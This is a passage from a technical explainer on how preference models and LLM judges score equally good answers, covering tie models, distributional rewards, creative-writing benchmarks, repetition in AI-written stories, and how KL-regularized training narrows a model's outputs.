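| Skywork V2 | 88.2 | 46.1 | 71.4 | 45.2 |
| GRM | 83.3 | 44.1 | 67.7 | 41.4 |
| ArmoRM | 68.6 | 20.6 | 49.4 | 35.4 |

Skywork V1 almost always scored every right answer above every wrong one, but it gave equal answers similar scores less than half the time. In the last column, all wrong answers to a prompt also count as equally bad, so part of the shortfall may come from wrong answers that differ in quality.

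In one of the researchers' examples, the task is to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, −1.3 and Robert Farah, a men's doubles champion, −19.3. Barbora Strýcová and Hsieh Su-wei won the women's doubles together but scored −1.7 and −8.2. If the scores are read literally under the Bradley–Terry model, the 18-point gap between Djokovic and Farah means that people would prefer the first answer by about 66 million to one. Farah also scored slightly below Jack Sock, a wrong answer.

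A preference model can score equally good answers differently even if it never ranks a worse answer above a better one. Suppose each step in quality is worth 1 point, and the model's bias for or against an answer is always less than half a point. Better answers always score higher, so the model would get a perfect score on standard benchmarks, but the scores of two equally good answers can differ by almost a full point.

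The Ties test also permits some favoritism, because a model can consistently score red above green and still pass both conditions if the wrong answers score far enough below. This is harmless when a developer wants to reject wrong answers, but when all the sampled answers are right, the difference between their scores is the whole training signal. The test covers only short answers that are plainly right or wrong, so a high score doesn't show that a model would treat two good stories alike.

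### Merging scores that are too close to separate

Viswanathan and colleagues' remedy needs no new training data. They run the preference model four times on each answer, randomly switching off 2% of its internal units each time, to estimate how uncertain the score is. They then group answers whose scores probably lie within a set distance of one another and give every answer in a group the same whole-number reward.

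This made all four preference models score equal answers more alike, but also made them somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. For Skywork V1, the share of equal answers scored alike rose from 42.4% to 52.5%, while the share of right–wrong pairs ranked correctly by a clear margin fell from 99.2% to 97.4%. For GRM, the first share rose from 41.4% to 78.5% and the second fell from 97.0% to 82.6%.

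The official Ties scores fell for all four, and GRM's dropped from 67.7 to 45.1. A prompt fails the accuracy condition if even one wrong answer is in the same group as a right one.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the original and the merged scores. Merging improved the trained model by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14. Some of the largest gains came where training on the original scores had made the model much worse. With ArmoRM, for example, accuracy on a math benchmark fell from 47.2% before training to 20.8% with the original scores, but only to 45.1% with the merged ones. The tests covered mathematics and following instructions, and the researchers did not measure whether the model's answers became more varied.

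### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues changed what the preference model predicts. Instead of one score, theirs outputs a distribution of scores, which represents how much different people or different criteria would value the answer. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single 15-to-10 vote is ambiguous, because a gap of 0.36 with both standard deviations at 1 and a gap of 3.6 with both at 10 each predict 60% of the vote. The model has to learn to distinguish these cases from other comparisons. For example, an answer that half of the raters dislike will often lose to mediocre answers, unlike one that everybody finds decent.

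The researchers tested the method in a simulation that represented answers as numbers from 0 to 1. All raters valued an answer below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 up, half of the raters valued an answer at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. The model correctly identified the answers that divided the raters, predicting wide distributions only for those.

They also tested the method on real choices about chatbot answers. Some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the pooled data didn't show which question each rater had answered. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in value the answers themselves explained:

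r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²)

This was 0.89 for the helpfulness choices alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness choices alone, and 0.53 for the two together. The lower combined value shows that the model detected disagreement among the pooled raters without any information about its cause.

The wider distributions helped identify harmful answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary preference model scored that answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. The best distributional model did so 13.4% of the time when the researchers graded each answer by the lowest 1% of its distribution. It correctly predicted which answer people found more helpful 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement on harmful answers came from the pessimistic grading, since without it the same model scored the harmful answer higher 32.1%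 of the time.

A pessimistic score, which gives extra weight to low predicted ratings, suits safety, where one serious objection should count heavily. But it would penalize a joke that divides readers even more than averaging does, scoring it below one that everyone finds mediocre. A predicted spread of ratings shows that people disagree, but the developer still has to decide whether the disagreement is a warning or a difference in taste.

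*WildReward* (2026), a preference model that predicts probabilities for ordered rating levels, had an average calibration error of 2.76%, meaning that its confidence closely matched how often it was right. But every test pair had one answer marked as better, so the result doesn't show how the model scores equally good answers.

### Modeling ties explicitly

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties decades ago. In Rao and Kupper's version from 1967, which Liu and colleagues apply to preference models, a parameter θ of at least 1 sets how readily people declare a tie:

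P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + θ × e^r(B))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred to B) − P(B preferred to A)

When θ is 1, ties never occur and the formula reduces to the original. When θ is 2 and the answers are equally good, each outcome has a probability of one third. In Davidson's 1970 version, a tie is also most likely between equally good answers, but the odds among people who have a preference still follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

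The choice of model changes the scores considerably. Here are the gaps for the vote in which 7 people preferred the river, 2 preferred the glacier and 16 had no preference:

| Treatment of the 16 ties | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| Split evenly, Bradley–Terry | 0.41 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.75 |
| Davidson | 1.25 |
| Dropped, Bradley–Terry | 1.25 |

Although most people had no preference, both tie models produce a wider gap between the two metaphors' scores than splitting the ties does, because they represent indifference in a tie parameter instead of in the scores. Liu and colleagues consider the wider gap more accurate and propose a correction that recovers it from datasets with forced choices. But a developer who uses only the scores as a reward discards the tie parameter, so training favors the higher-scoring metaphor more strongly.

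Fitting many pairs with one shared tie parameter helps the model give equally good answers similar scores. A tie is most probable when the two scores are equal, so every pair labeled as a tie pulls its scores toward each other. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies the same principle to a method that trains a language model directly on pairs, without a separate preference model.

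Liu and colleagues report that language models trained with ties did better than those trained with the ordinary formula. However, other language models labeled the ties, because few datasets include ties marked by people. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method works when people have no preference between two answers.

### Scores for groups and individuals

Another way to avoid pooling is to score the same output differently for different people. The score becomes r(x, y, z), where z identifies a group of raters or summarizes one person's earlier choices. In the example with three metaphors, separate models for the two groups would rank the river first for 15 people and the glacier first for the other ten.

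Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of the possible gain, although it separated the choices by criterion, not by person. A model trained only on the helpfulness choices predicted those choices with 72.6% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for a model trained on all the choices. It also gave the harmful answer the higher score on 52.4% of the trick prompts, about twice the pooled model's rate. Separate scores fit each group better, but they don't reflect what the other group would have objected to. A personal model also has no choices to learn from when a user is new.

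Personal scores may only move the narrowing from the whole population to each user. If someone enjoys both metaphors but likes the river slightly better, their personal model will score the river higher, and a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer will give them the river every time. The 25 users together would see two metaphors instead of one, but each user would still see only one. This matters most for repeated requests, such as ideas for dinner or a bedtime story.

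A person's tastes also vary over time. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention that the day of the week could affect a rater's choices without appearing in the data, so even a personal model combines different moods into one ranking. A model that learned from a user's ties could score the river and the glacier equally and let the system alternate between them. But it would still score each answer on its own, so it couldn't account for someone who may prefer the glacier only because they have already had the river three times this week.

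## Creative writing: judges, experts and sameness between texts

How original a story seems depends on what its reader has already read. A reader may find a story about a lonely lighthouse keeper fresh, but not if they have already read nine others like it. A grader that receives only the prompt and the story therefore lacks some of the information it needs to judge originality.

Fiction also can't be graded with software tests or checked against a source text, and a good story may have nothing in common with a reference story. Grading therefore depends on readers' opinions, and informed readers often disagree.

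### Fourteen questions about a story

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) tried to make expert opinion more consistent by dividing it into small questions. They started from the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, a psychological test with tasks such as thinking up unusual uses for an object. It measures fluency (the number of ideas), flexibility (the number of categories they cover), originality, and elaboration (their level of detail). With the help of eight writing experts, they turned these four measures into 14 yes-or-no questions about a finished story, such as whether it has a subtext.

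The change from ideas to stories altered what the test measures. In the original test, fluency and flexibility describe a set of answers from one person. In the new version, they describe a single story. Fluency includes pacing and the ending, and flexibility includes the range of perspectives. A writer who produced the same excellent story every time would do badly on the original test and very well on the new one.

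The researchers took 12 stories from the *New Yorker* and had three language models write a story of similar length from a one-sentence summary of each plot. Ten experts graded the 48 stories, three per story, without knowing who had written them. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, compared with 30.0% for Claude 1.3, 27.9% for GPT-4 and 8.7% for GPT-3.5.

The experts agreed only moderately on individual questions, with an average kappa of 0.41. Agreement was lowest, at 0.27, on whether a story was coherent and whether it balanced scenes with exposition. The experts agreed more on the total number of tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69. Part of that agreement probably comes from the choice of stories, since it is easier to agree that a *New Yorker* story beats one by GPT-3.5 than to rank two good stories.

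When the same three models answered the 14 questions, their agreement with the experts' majority verdicts was close to zero, with average kappas between −0.01 and 0.04. All three models are long out of date, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest. But the judges missed even a large gap in quality between the stories.

### Predicting which story readers upvote

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger and less expert group of readers. Users of the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts write stories for a shared prompt and vote for those they like. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as better.

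Votes also depend on things other than quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Each story needed at least ten votes, and the two vote totals had to differ by at least 25%. The winner had to be the newer story, because older stories have had more time to collect votes. The longer story had won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 2,480 pairs for testing, and a similar process gave 43,827 for training.

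The best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the winner 73% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-4.1, 58% for Llama 3.1 8B and 50% for guessing. Preference models trained on the other pairs reached 78%, while judges trained to write out their reasoning before the verdict reached 72%.

The researchers then tested their best preference model on new stories by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It ranked 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowdworkers compared the top story with the bottom one. They chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's picks matched the crowdworkers' choices no better than chance. The preference model ranked these pairs furthest apart, so its ranking of the stories in between probably matches people's preferences even less.

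Because the researchers dropped pairs with similar vote totals, *LitBench* can't show whether a grader treats two equally popular stories alike.

### Writing leaderboards in 2026

Public leaderboards for creative writing differ mainly in who grades the texts. LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3* describes EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, which runs each of 32 prompts three times. An LLM judge scores the texts against a rubric and compares models in pairs to give them Elo ratings, like those in chess.

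Another benchmark asks each model for 500 stories of 400–500 words. According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, every story must include ten randomly assigned elements, among them a character, an object, a setting and a tone. In the original version, seven LLM judges answered 16 questions about each story, and the model's score was the average on a scale from 0 to 10. Since August 2025 the benchmark has compared pairs of stories instead. A model's rating can now change when other models join or leave the comparison, even if its own stories stay the same.

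*The human-authorship halo* (2025) notes that Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, has a separate creative-writing ranking. Anonymity matters here because readers' beliefs about who wrote a text can affect their judgment. The paper cites research in which readers found identical metaphors more meaningful when told that a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them.

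Surge AI, a company that sells training data, criticizes both kinds of leaderboard. It argues that Arena users decide within seconds and so favor confident, polished prose. It also reports that EQ-Bench's judge agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". In one example, the prompt asked for a short story about going from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The judge preferred a version with four metaphors in its first five sentences and rated it better at avoiding clichés, while the expert called the metaphors "excessive to the point of parody".

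Surge AI was promoting a competing benchmark, *Hemingway-bench*, and "as little as" suggests that 43% was the worst of several results. Its leaderboard relies on professional writers, who made more than 5,000 blind comparisons for the first edition. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with a rating of 1118, followed by Gemini 3.6 Flash with 1075.

LLM judges may still be useful for comparing models. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that their ratings match people's well when used to rank story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly for individual stories. Averaging over many stories cancels out a judge's random errors but not a consistent bias, such as a preference for metaphors.

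Agreement between judges doesn't rule out a shared taste either. *SAGE* (2026) grades how much a story offers for interpretation. Two LLM judges agreed more than 94% of the time, but their scores did not significantly separate canonical fiction from pulp. They did better on 15 pairs of stories with well-established critical reputations, matching the critics on 13.

### Trained writers, general readers and LLM judges

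An LLM judge is supposed to predict what people think, but people with different training can disagree about which text is better. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had writers and language models imitate 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The 28 writers came from leading American graduate writing programs. They also served as expert readers, though they never judged their own excerpts, alongside 516 college-educated general readers. Each reader chose between one human and one AI excerpt, both unlabeled.

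Some of the AI excerpts came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with instructions and examples. The others came from GPT-4o after further training on the relevant author's complete works. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt. The figures for the prompted models are calculated from the published odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Model trained on the author |
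|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| Experts, likeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, likeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

For the prompted models, experts and general readers disagreed about which side wrote better. A preference model trained on the experts' choices would penalize these models' usual style, while one trained on the general readers' choices would reward it. The experts also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did, with a kappa on quality of 0.41 versus 0.08. General readers may have varied tastes, or many may have seen little difference but had to choose because they could not declare a tie.

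Experts and general readers also gave different reasons. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyzed the explanations from what appears to be the same experiment, with 131 general readers. These readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a text was easy to follow, while experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

The experts disliked excerpts from prompted AI but slightly preferred those from the specially trained models to human work. They tended to reject excerpts that detection software flagged as AI-generated, and clichés explained part of this. The software flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of those from the specially trained models. However, a short excerpt doesn't test plot, and all of these models are old by 2026 standards.

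Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared people with an LLM judge on newer material. They took 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 stories each. People and the judge rated every story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing its source. Here are the averages for four of them:

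| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | LLM judge: human stories | LLM judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

People rated the AI stories significantly higher on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration, while the judge rated them higher on all 11. The judge gave every AI story the maximum for creativity, originality and four other qualities, so its scores on those six qualities could not distinguish between AI stories, even ones written by different models.

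The judge's scores for the human stories varied more but still correlated weakly at best with people's opinions. Kendall's τ was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge seems to have assessed how detailed a story was much more reliably than how surprising it was.

Tutone and colleagues used only one judge, an open model, so stronger judges may do better. The human and AI stories also answered different prompts, and the human authors were forum users, whose stories may contain more language errors than a model's. Polish could therefore explain some of the judge's preference, although people who read the same stories were much less impressed by it.

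### Better stories, more alike

In all these studies, readers and judges assessed stories one or two at a time. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) also compared the stories with one another. They had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. One group worked without help, another could get one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could get up to five.

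Other people then rated the stories. Those by writers with access to five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how publishable a story was. But the stories written with AI ideas were more alike than the unaided ones. Novelty scores could rise despite this because no rater had the whole collection in mind.

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024) found a similar effect in argumentative essays. Participants wrote alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. Essays by different people were more alike when written with InstructGPT than when written alone, but GPT-3 had no significant effect. The increase came from the text that InstructGPT supplied, and the participants' own sentences were no less varied.

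#### Elias in the lighthouse

People who write with an AI add something of their own. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) studied stories that AI models wrote without a human co-writer. They used four small models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI. They gave each model five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times per version, producing 20,000 stories.

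At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1%, and the names Elias, Mara and Elara in 26.5%, 16.7% and 13.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary books.

The researchers could look for the pattern's origin because the Allen Institute publishes the training data of its model, OLMo 3. The 11 words were rare in the web pages and other documents from which the model first learned language. They were more common in the later, much smaller datasets used to train it to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Of the 78,958 stories in those datasets, 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words.

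Fewer than 4% of the stories in the later training data had any of the words that ended up in most of the models' stories, so frequency alone can't explain why the models use those words so often. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and leaves gentle tales about lighthouse keepers. They haven't tested this idea.

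The 3,053 stories may have caused the pattern, but the study doesn't prove it. Some may contain only an ordinary word from the list, such as "baker" or "mayor". The researchers did not train a model without these stories to see whether Elias disappeared. Where the data paired a preferred answer with a rejected one, they counted only the preferred one, so the figures don't show whether preferred stories used these words more than rejected ones. Nobody outside the companies can run the same search for the three commercial models.

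#### Measuring how often names repeat

A more detailed prompt than "Write a story" might produce more variety. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested 20 models with prompts that required five pictured items in a fixed order. The models wrote 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German.

To measure repetition, the researchers calculated the chance that two characters picked at random have the same name. If there are N named characters and name i occurs c_i times, this is:

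SR = Σ_i c_i(c_i − 1) / (N(N − 1))

If four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six all have different names, SR is (4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or 0.13. SR is a set-level score because it has no value for a single character.

With ordinary prompts, SR averaged 7.3%, and a model's most common name went to more than a fifth of its characters. The real-life popularity of names doesn't fully explain this repetition. Leo was the top name in both the French stories and the French birth register, but it accounted for 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of births.

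Telling the models to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Forbidding each model's 20 most common names did, but other names then became common, such as Hemlock in stories by Google's Gemma. These new names were much less dominant than the old ones, and the total SR fell to about 1.6%, so the researchers' comparison to squeezing a balloon is a little harsh. A clearer drawback is that the models began to invent names. In English, the share of names found in official records fell from 52% to 20%.

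Their own method worked best. The model writes the story with blanks for the names and proposes five sets of names to fill them. A program then counts how often each name has been used before and rejects any set with an overused one. This cut SR to 0.4% and kept most of the names realistic, but used 3.3 times as many tokens.

More varied names don't make the stories more varied, though. By *NoveltyBench*'s proposed standard, a story with only the names changed is still the same story. Under a slightly milder version of the method, the average similarity in meaning between stories fell by just 0.013. Names are still a useful warning sign because they are easy to count, and a model that calls every heroine Elara may also repeat its plots.

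### Why grading one story at a time misses this

When judges grade stories one at a time, a model that writes about a lighthouse every time can score as well as one that never repeats itself. A benchmark's prompts can also hide repetition. The 500-story benchmark assigns a random character and setting to each story, so the prompts make the stories vary, even if the model would choose a lighthouse half the time on its own. EQ-Bench runs each prompt three times, which could reveal some repetition, but only if a grader compared the three stories with one another.

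Comparing stories in pairs doesn't solve the problem either. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had three people compare stories with ordinary names to stories from their own method. By majority vote, the readers found the new names more natural in six pairs and the ordinary names more natural in two, with four ties. The ordinary stories won on creativity in seven of the ten pairs that had a winner. Neither result is statistically significant, and the sample is tiny. But there is little reason to expect a clear preference, because a reader who sees the name Elara in one story can't tell that it appears in so many others.

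People notice repetition when they read enough. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* read an average of about 14 stories each. When the researchers asked how they had recognized the AI-written ones, some mentioned words that recurred across stories, including "inky", "etched" and "tendrils". None of the 14 questions covered repetition across stories, so it could not directly affect a story's grade.

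### Who loses when stories are alike

A person who asks for a bedtime story wants a good one, and their child enjoys it no less if a million other families hear a similar story. On this view, sameness is not a fault in any answer, and a grader is right to ignore it. Doshi and Hauser's results partly support this argument, since readers rated the AI-assisted stories higher. Many readers also like familiar plots, as the popularity of genre fiction shows, and pushing a model toward rarer ideas could give this family a worse story to benefit strangers.

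The argument is sound for a single request but weakens quickly when the same person asks again. If someone drew ten stories at random from Hamilton and Mimno's collection, there would be about a 99% chance that at least two had a lighthouse. A parent who wants a new story every night would notice the repetition within a week or two.

Editors, teachers and contest judges read texts by many different people, so they see the repetition even if each author used an AI only once. Writers lose out too, because an AI's suggestion helps them less if rival writers receive the same one. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe this as a social dilemma, in which each user benefits but the overall range of stories shrinks. No individual writer can fix it by giving up the AI, since the others would still have its help.

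Tutone and colleagues warn of a feedback loop if developers train new models on AI-written stories that LLM judges have selected. A judge that gives every AI story full marks for originality would not filter out repetitive stories, such as the many about lighthouse keepers, from the training data.

Sameness does almost no harm in some kinds of writing. For example, Surge AI's prompts include emails to landlords, and a landlord has no reason to mind receiving two identical polite requests to fix a boiler.

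## How training on a score narrows a model's answers

After learning language from general text, the models that wrote the lighthouse stories went through several more stages of training. In some of these stages, developers reward a model for answers that score well. A short calculation gives the distribution of answers that this training pushes a model toward. It shows how a slight preference for some good answers over others can make the model almost certain to give the preferred ones.

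### The distribution that training aims for

A model trained only to maximize a score could drift into text that scores well but reads badly. Many developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. This may be a *base model*, which has learned only from general text, or one that has already learned to follow instructions. Let p0(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, p(y) the probability after training, and R(y) the answer's score. The goal is the distribution p that maximizes:

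J(p) = Σ_y p(y) × R(y) − β × KL(p, p0)

KL(p, p0) = Σ_y p(y) × ln(p(y) / p0(y))

The first term of J is the average score. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible distribution is:

p\*(y) = p0(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Writing out the divergence between any distribution p and p\* gives:

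KL(p, p\*) = KL(p, p0) − (average score under p)/β + ln Z = ln Z − J(p)/β

Rearranging this gives J(p) = β × (ln Z − KL(p, p\*)). Z and β don't depend on p, so J(p) is highest when KL(p, p\*) is zero, which happens only if p equals p\*.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two answers, A and B, so that Z cancels:

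p\*(A) / p\*(B) = (p0(A) / p0(B)) × e^((R(A) − R(B))/β)

If the two answers have the same score, the last factor is 1, and their relative odds are the same as in the starting model. If the scores differ, the odds change exponentially with the difference.

Take the vote in which 15 of 25 people preferred the river metaphor to the glacier. A preference model fitted to that vote scores the river 0.41 higher. Suppose the starting model writes the two metaphors equally often. Leaving other answers aside, the best distribution would be:

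| β | River | Glacier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

At β = 1, the model would write the two metaphors in the same proportions as the vote, in which 60% of people preferred the river. At β = 0.1, the odds in favor of the river would rise from 1.5:1 to 1.5^10:1, or about 58:1. This narrowing comes from maximizing the preference model's score, even though the score accurately reflects the vote.

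According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers now mostly use a small fixed β, and many recipes for training reasoning models have no penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, a score difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. Values of β from different projects aren't directly comparable, though, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

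A developer can't easily choose β to keep good answers in balance either. Suppose the starting model writes the river 12 times as often as the glacier, but the glacier scores 0.25 higher. After training, the river is 3.4 times as likely as the glacier if β is 0.2, but the glacier is 12 times as likely as the river if β is 0.05. The two are equally likely only when β is near 0.1, and a different pair of answers would need a different value.

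*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. Since e^(R(y)/β) is never zero, every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability, and the paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That is true only in a very strict sense, because no user will ever see an answer with a probability of 10^−43.

The formula describes ideal training that runs to the end. Developers rarely train models that far, so a real model usually stays closer to where it started (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*).

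### A preference for familiar text

Small differences in score do more damage to variety if they consistently favor the answers that a model already gives most often. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human ratings have this effect. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have met before and to trust text that is easy to process. They model the resulting typicality bias as:

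R(y) = R_true(y) + α × ln p0(y)

R_true is the answer's real quality, and p0 is now a base model's probability for the answer, which measures how typical the text is. If raters don't care about familiarity, α is zero.

The researchers tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated chatbot answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5.

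Putting the biased score into the formula for the best distribution gives:

p\*(y) ∝ p0(y)^γ × e^(R_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same for all, so only p0(y)^γ matters. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which shifts probability toward the answers that were already most common. Suppose a model gives four equally good metaphors 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the time. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and the new shares are the squares of the old ones, rescaled to add up to 100%:

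| Metaphor | Starting model | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 60% | 83% | 97% |
| Sculptor | 25% | 14% | 3% |
| Glacier | 10% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Candle | 5% | 1% | under 0.1% |

This resembles lowering the temperature, except that the change is built into the model.

The evidence that the bias exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the formula gives γ = 6.7, which would leave only the river metaphor. But the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Correcting for this gives γ = 1 + α/(βN) for an answer of N tokens, which is 1.57 for a ten-token metaphor and 1.06 for a 100-token paragraph. Some of what α measures may also be real quality, since the more predictable of two equally correct answers may often be the clearer one.

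### Collapse under a pass-or-fail reward

A pass-or-fail reward gives every accepted answer a score of 1, so there are no small differences to magnify. If all four metaphors pass, the formula leaves them unchanged at 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%.

Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the best distribution approaches the *filtered model*, the starting model with the failing answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to total 100%. In the paper's example, a model gives five answers with probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%, and only the first three pass. The filtered model gives those three with probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%.

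GX-Chen and colleagues still count this as a failure if the starting model was narrow, because they call a distribution varied only when all high-scoring answers are likely. A model that compared time to a river 95% of the time before training would keep doing so, even if the grader accepted many other metaphors. It would pass if the standard were only that training should not reduce variety.

In practice, models often lose variety under pass-or-fail rewards. A model that always repeats one correct answer still gets the maximum average score, so only the penalty favors the filtered model, and its effect is weak when β is small.

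#### Limits on what a model can represent

Dymetman argues that the weak preference is easily overturned, because a language model can't represent every possible distribution. Two of the candidates in the paper's example illustrate the problem:

| | Answers 1, 2 and 3 (pass) | Answers 4 and 5 (fail) | Pass rate | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied candidate | 18.6%, 40.9%, 33.5% | 2.8%, 4.2% | 93% | 0.44 |
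| Narrow candidate | 5%, 5%, 88% | 1%, 1% | 98% | 1.22 |

The varied candidate is close to the filtered model but fails 7% of the time. The narrow one gives the same answer 88% of the time. Suppose training can reach these two distributions but not the filtered model. The objective is the pass rate minus β times the divergence. At β = 0.1, the varied candidate scores 0.886 and the narrow one 0.858. At β = 0.01, the narrow one scores higher, 0.968 to 0.926. The two score equally at a β of about 0.064, so a developer who lowers β to get more correct answers may get less variety among them. Dymetman supports the argument with a small simulation, which can't show how often this choice arises with large language models.

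#### Frequent answers get more updates

Another explanation concerns the path that training takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a simplified model with one adjustable number per answer. If a_A is the advantage of answer A (its score minus the current average), then as training proceeds:

rate of change of ln(p_A / p_B) = p_A × a_A − p_B × a_B

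Two answers with the same score have the same advantage. The more probable one appears in more samples, so it gets more of the updates and its lead in probability grows.

Suppose a model writes the river metaphor 30% of the time, the glacier metaphor 15%, and something unacceptable 55%. Both metaphors score 1 and the average score is 0.45, so both have an advantage of 0.55. If we treat the failures as a single outcome and follow the equation until they fall to 1%, the river reaches 90% and the glacier 9%. The odds of the river over the glacier rise from 2:1 to more than 10:1, even though the grader scored them equally.

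Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable seems too strong. When all the good answers have equal scores, the drift toward a single answer slows as the failures disappear, because every advantage then approaches zero. A model may therefore stop drifting well before it gives only one answer.

Results from small experiments also conflict. In a grid world with several equally good targets, Sinha and colleagues found that GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, even with a bonus for exploration. In a simulation by Nicolicioiu and colleagues with two equally rewarded regions, GRPO kept probability on both whenever β was above zero.

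#### Self-distillation

How a training method uses the verdicts also affects how much the model's answers narrow. In the form of *self-distillation* that Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied, a pass-or-fail check first identifies which of the model's answers are correct. A copy of the model then receives one of these correct answers and uses it to guide the model's other answers word by word. Answers that resemble the one it received get more support, and that one is usually of the most common kind. The method therefore has the same weakness as reference-based scoring, with the model's own typical answer as the reference.

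The researchers proved that the best distribution under this method can be narrower than the starting model's, even among equally correct answers. An ideal pass-or-fail reward doesn't cause this narrowing. They also trained a small Qwen model to find paths through graphs, where they could count the different kinds of route. The self-distilled model did well when given one attempt, but it used fewer kinds of route than models trained with GRPO. It failed completely on a set of test graphs with some routes blocked.

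### Variety before and after training

#### Summaries

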